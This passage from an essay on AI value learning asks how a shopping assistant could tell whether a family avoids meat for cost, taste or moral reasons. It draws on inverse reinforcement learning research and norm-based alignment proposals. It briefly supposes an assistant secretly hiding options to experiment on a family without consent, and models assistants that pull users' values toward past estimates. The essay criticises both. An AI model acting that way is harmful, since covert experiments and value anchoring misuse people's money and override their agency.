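| 0.5 | 100 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 90% |

The second row might describe a family that merely dislikes meat and would have to give the chicken away. With the original costs, the question isn't worth asking if *p* is below 12.5 percent. If the cost of asking is above about 3.3, perhaps because the question humiliates people, asking is never the best choice. The assistant should then buy the chicken if *p* is above 83 percent and otherwise leave it.

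Thresholds only help if the system's probabilities are sound. After ten meals, the robot that wrongly counted fish among a villager's options gave odds of 470,000 to 1 in favor of the wrong explanation, which would clear every threshold in the table. For foods that many people have rules about, it seems wiser to have the assistant ask the first time, however confident it is.

Repeated shopping makes this harder to justify by averages alone. Suppose the assistant will shop for the family for 50 weeks and would learn at once if a chicken upset them. Buying one in the first week, and continuing only if they are pleased, is worth 0.7 × 4 × 50 − 0.3 × 20 = 134. Asking once is only slightly better, at 139.5, and never trying is worth 0. By this calculation, an assistant that can't ask should buy a chicken to find out whether the family has a rule against it. But the calculation assumes that the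 benefit of later chickens can make up for breaking the rule, which isn't true for some people.

### Watching the same people in different conditions

An assistant could also wait for the family's circumstances to change. If the family eats meat when a relative pays for dinner, the assistant learns more about their reasons than it would from another year of receipts.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much an observer can learn by changing an agent's environment. In its example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square called *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward from another square, *y*, and pass through *y* whenever this doesn't lengthen the trip. Both explanations predict the same routes in the first maze. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new routes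 reveal that *y* is rewarding too. The agent's choices in another maze show roughly how rewarding *y* is, because it settles for *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away.

An experimenter who could decide where every action leads would need few experiments to learn how much an agent values each state. She could find the best state by making the agent choose between pairs of states, halving the candidates each time, and then find the worst in the same way. For each remaining state, she could offer the agent a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, adjusting the odds until the agent was nearly indifferent. Because she can test many states at once, about 21 experiments would be enough to place 100 states to within 1 percent of the range from worst to best. She would still not know the units in which the agent measures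 reward, but Amin and Singh argue that this doesn't matter.

They consider such power unrealistic, so they also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 each, and the rest were worth nothing. One algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. After 25 mazes, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The best result from a single maze was an error above 5. These figures assume that the agent never makes mistakes and that the observer knows what the agent would do from every square.

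Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, use the noisy choice formula instead. Choices in a single environment leave the reward undetermined by one number for each state. They prove that also observing choices under the same reward in a second, sufficiently different environment determines the reward, except for a constant added to every reward. The environments can differ in where actions lead or in how much weight the agent gives to the future.

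This would separate two villagers from an earlier example, who both ate fish at about 0.7 percent of meals. One dreaded the day of disgrace that followed eating it, and the other disliked fish. If the neighbours began to notice only half of all fish meals, the first villager would eat fish at about 11 percent of meals, while the second would stay at 0.7 percent.

The exact condition concerns functions *w* and *w̃* that attach a number to each state. The two environments are different enough if the equation

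*w*(*s*) − γ E[*w*(*s′*)] = *w̃*(*s*) − γ̃ Ẽ[*w̃*(*s′*)]

can hold for every state and action only when *w* or *w̃* is the same number everywhere. (The marks distinguish the second environment's discount rate and averages from the first's.) A small change can meet this condition and still be useless in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that errors in the estimated choice probabilities matter more when the equations are nearly redundant. If the neighbours noticed 99 percent of fish meals instead of all of them, an observer would need more than 100,000 meals to tell the two villagers apart.

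The proof also assumes that people want the same things in both environments. That is often false for norms. For example, a family may keep a rule at home and relax it abroad. Sometimes the observer will find that no single reward fits both sets of choices, which gives her reason to doubt the assumption, but she may also find one that fits by accident.

Even a correct reward doesn't include the reason for it, so guilt and distaste may still look alike. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) suggests combining observations from several tasks with a person's active help in resolving the system's uncertainty. That combination seems right here, because the person can explain what her choices leave unclear.

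### Why experiments need consent

Amin and Singh's examples of people and animals to learn from include a mouse in a maze, a driver asked to cross several kinds of terrain, and a website visitor. The driver knows about the test, but the visitor may not.

A shopping assistant could likewise hide the lentils from the family's list of options to see whether they turn to meat. It would learn something, but it would be using their money and their dinner for an experiment they never agreed to. The algorithm that chose the mazes ranked them by how much they would reveal and ignored what it was like to be inside them. By that standard, the best test of a food taboo might be to leave a hungry person alone with the forbidden food. If she ate it, the observer would learn that hunger can make her break her rule, but she would have to live with having broken it.

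Consent also improves the evidence. Someone who hears about a test beforehand can say which changes she would refuse, and her refusal may itself reveal a norm. People who discover a secret test may start performing for the observer. Researchers offered latrine vouchers to families in Bangladesh and driving lessons to women in Riyadh, and both groups could decline. The assistant can give people the same choice by mentioning the voucher.

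A system can also learn from changes that nobody arranged as a test, such as a sale, a pay rise or a wedding. Rawat and Rust describe a system that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Such data cover many roads and traffic conditions without anyone having to set up obstacles. People should still know what the company infers from their trips.

### What to ask

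The assistant can decide about one chicken without knowing the family's reasons, by asking whether they would like it. The reasons matter for later decisions. If the family has a rule against meat, the assistant should also check the stock cubes and the gelatine in the sweets. If they are short of money, it should look for other vouchers.

| To tell apart | Ask | Or notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and dislike | Would you want meat if it cost no more than lentils? | Whether they order it when someone else pays |
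| Cost and a norm | Is there any food I should never bring home? | Whether they keep a chicken that a neighbour gives them |
| Dislike and a social norm | Would anyone you know mind if you ate meat? | Whether they eat it where nobody knows them |
| Dislike and a moral rule | Would you mind if your child ate meat at a friend's house? | Whether they avoid it even where they can't taste it, as in gelatine |
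| A social norm and a moral rule | If everyone you know ate meat and thought it fine, would you? | How they excuse a lapse |

Each row helps only if the family's reason is one of the two it compares. For example, a guest who orders vegetables when someone else pays may dislike meat or may have a rule against it. Reasons can also combine, so it makes sense to begin by asking which foods the assistant should never bring home. If the answer is meat, the assistant can rule out buying it, whatever the family's budget or tastes.

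The wording matters too. A proud family that hears "Is it because you can't afford it?" may claim a principle it doesn't have, and a polite one may accept a chicken that it will throw away. Suppose a fifth of the families who lack money say they don't eat meat, and a share *e* of the families with a norm say yes to the chicken. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.3 × *e* × 20 − 0.5 = 1.74 − 6*e*

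If more than 29 percent of the families with a norm give the polite answer, asking is worse than doing nothing.

Asking can also fail because the assistant asks the wrong person. A husband who set up the account may describe his own rule as the household's, while his wife may experience it as a constraint. People who depend on the organisation that is asking may give whatever answer keeps its help coming. Adaptive preferences and mistaken beliefs about other people can mislead an assistant as they do an interviewer.

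Still, systems often fail to ask even when asking would be easy. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield gives an example in a talk, *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025). A model that has learned not to draw only white men may produce absurd pictures of German soldiers in 1943. Hadfield argues that a human designer would know what the client wanted, or would ask whether the client was a history professor or Lin-Manuel Miranda, whose musical *Hamilton* cast actors of colour as America's founders.

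### Should a system learn preferences or norms?

Asking settles what to do about a chicken, but not what the system should try to learn. Researchers have mostly chosen preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a proxy for them. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that philosophers increasingly question treating values and preferences as the same.

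In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the most developed case against preferences. They argue that people derive preferences from values and reasons, and revise them as they learn, reflect or adapt to what is available, so preferences are not basic. They allow that a system can reasonably learn a reward function in a narrow setting where people are willing to trade one thing against another. One of their examples is buying groceries, where shoppers routinely weigh quality against cost.

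That permission doesn't extend to the family's case. A learned exchange rate between taste and price works well for choosing tomatoes, but a family with a moral rule isn't weighing meat against its price. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues exclude settings with sharp moral dilemmas, but an assistant looking at receipts may not detect that it is in one.

They propose that a system should follow norms that suit its role, and that people should negotiate those norms. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. The assistant would not assume it knows for certain what someone wants, or apply what it learned in one setting to another without good reason. It would leave hard choices to the person, let her values change without manipulating them, and respect other people's values. They add that much current training already works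 like this. When companies pay people to compare a model's answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the rater would enjoy.

One advantage of the proposal is that a rule for assistants such as "ask before buying a kind of food this household has never bought" is easy to state and can be followed without knowing whether the household could not buy the food or chose not to. However, whoever writes the rule still has to decide how often the assistant should ask, and that depends on how harmful each of the two errors is.

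The disagreement is sharper when a system serves many people. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding up their preferences. Suppose that each person and the system obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that they share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. Its goal must then take the form

*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*U*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*x*) + … + *wₙUₙ*(*x*)

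where *Uᵢ* measures how much person *i* values an outcome *x*, and *wᵢ* is the weight she gets. Suppose 90 villagers would each gain 1 from a fish market beside a shrine, and 10 would each lose 5 because they think it a desecration. With equal weights the sum is 90 − 50 = 40, so the system builds the market.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's preferences are often incomplete and hard to compare, and that no developer has the incentive to build a system that impartially maximises everyone's preferences. They propose that the system follow standards that people could agree on despite their differences. Those standards might give some people a veto, for example by letting copyright holders block copies of their work. Where people haven't agreed, the system could follow what they would agree to under fair conditions. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025)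 also takes fair agreement as the ideal and proposes simpler approximations for when time and computing power are short.

A defender of preference learning can reply that norms may be unjust. The 10 villagers' veto protects a shrine, but a similar veto could keep women out of work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that many social norms are oppressive. They answer that a system should follow fairly negotiated norms, not whatever norms it finds. This is a good answer in principle, but the system then has to predict what people would accept under conditions that have never existed, and their behaviour is weak evidence of that.

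People also disagree about which norms count. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks whether one may stand in the middle of an escalator and block those who want to walk past. If reasonable people can't settle that, a system meant to follow "the norms" has to choose among them. A norm may also rest on a mistake about what other people think. In Riyadh, most men privately had no objection to women working, but a system that learned what men believed other men thought would have helped keep women at home.

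Learning preferences instead of norms doesn't avoid these problems, because oppressive norms shape what people want as well as what they do. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how a system should behave but not as the final standard, since what people want can be prejudiced or uninformed, and majority values can burden minorities. That position seems right. It also means that a system has to separate the causes of behavior whether it learns preferences or norms, so that it doesn't mistake what people do because they are poor for something they prefer or a rule they follow.

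### Reading sanctions and asking institutions

Hadfield has a different objection to extracting preferences from people's heads. She thinks what is in their heads depends on the group's shared judgements about what is acceptable, so a system should learn to read those judgements as a newcomer does. She advises paying attention to what people punish. This matters most for what she calls "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. A newcomer might guess that a group shares food, because sharing is useful, but couldn't guess that it forbids fish.

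In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) develop this into a research programme. They call a system *normatively competent* if it can detect sanctions, work out which actions caused them and adjust what it does. They measure competence by how closely the system's results approach those of an agent that already knows the rules. *Normative compliance* depends instead on how many forbidden actions the system takes, whether or not anyone punishes them. A competent system might still serve fish when nobody is looking, which would count against its compliance.

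If the only way to learn a rule is to break it, even the best newcomer must do worse on their measure than someone who already knows the rule. NormGym suggests that this is also a problem in practice, since current models learned mostly from their own violations.

Hadfield and colleagues therefore want systems to be able to consult a *classification institution*, which is anything that tells a group which actions are acceptable, from talk around a fire to a supreme court. For AI agents they propose *Model Specification Institutions*, in which citizens' assemblies, experts or juries would write standards and judge examples. Developers would not choose the members. An agent could train on the judged examples. It could also send a question while working and get either a jury's judgement or a prediction of what the jury would decide. For example, a retailers' association might use such an institution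 to tell its members' purchasing agents to ignore political pressure when choosing suppliers.

In the village, the newcomer's assistant could ask the institution whether it may bring fish into a home. If the institution said yes and was right, no shared rule would explain why people don't eat fish, and the assistant could look at prices and tastes. If the answer was no, the villagers might also lack boats. But many norms have no official body responsible for them, and an institution that represents a village may mainly reflect the views of its most powerful members. Hadfield and colleagues want institutions that listen to the group and are accountable to it, which many places don't have.

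Another part of their proposal makes mistakes more harmful. They think AI agents should help to enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law, because people will have less reason to obey rules if their trading partners stop caring whether they do. But a small supplier that hasn't paid its taxes may be defying the law or may have run out of money. If thousands of agents wrongly assumed defiance, they could shut the supplier out of trade because it was unable to pay.

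### When people disagree about the norm

Suppose the assistant has asked, and the family does have a rule against meat. That explains why the parents don't buy meat, but their teenage daughter may think the rule is wrong. In that case, the rule is an obstacle for her, even though it is a commitment for her parents. An assistant that respects "the family's values" sides with the parents, perhaps without anyone noticing, while one that puts a burger in her lunch sides with her.

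Hadfield and colleagues say that a competent agent should distinguish a breach meant to contest a norm from an accidental one, and be able to tell the person it serves what consequences she would probably face for the breach. Combined with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' account of a good assistant, this suggests a fairly modest role. The assistant could answer the daughter's questions honestly and warn her how her parents may react, while keeping meat out of the shared pot. It should not campaign for either side. If the rule seriously harmed her, for instance by keeping her from medicine she needed, respect for her parents' values would not be enough reason to help enforce it.

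An assistant can also obstruct change without taking a side, simply by remembering. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which each person has an assistant that keeps a running estimate of her values. If *V* is what she values now and *M* is the estimate, the assistant updates it by

*M*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)*M*ₜ + λ*V*ₜ

The assistant then pulls her values back towards *M* with strength α. Experience pulls them towards *E*, the values that would suit her present circumstances, with strength *w*. Other people and chance also affect her values in the full model. Without them, if *E* moves steadily by *v* in each period, the equations imply that her values trail behind it by

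(*v* / *w*) × (1 + α/λ)

With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.05, she trails five times as far behind as she would without an assistant. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.5, she trails only 1.4 times as far behind. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a "trust trap", in which people keep relying on an assistant because it agrees with them, even though both now lag behind the world around them.

The model assumes that assistants pull people towards their past selves. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models changed people's opinions, but no evidence that ordinary shopping assistants have this effect. The model also treats *E* as the best values to hold, so it hardly accounts for someone who is right to resist her surroundings, though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be morally necessary.

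Faster learning is also risky. With λ at 0.5, one burger on a hungry evening would move the assistant's estimate halfway from "never eats meat" to "eats meat", though the daughter may regret the burger and keep the rule for the rest of her life. The assistant would do better to ask her and the rest of the family from time to time whether there is still any food it should never bring home.
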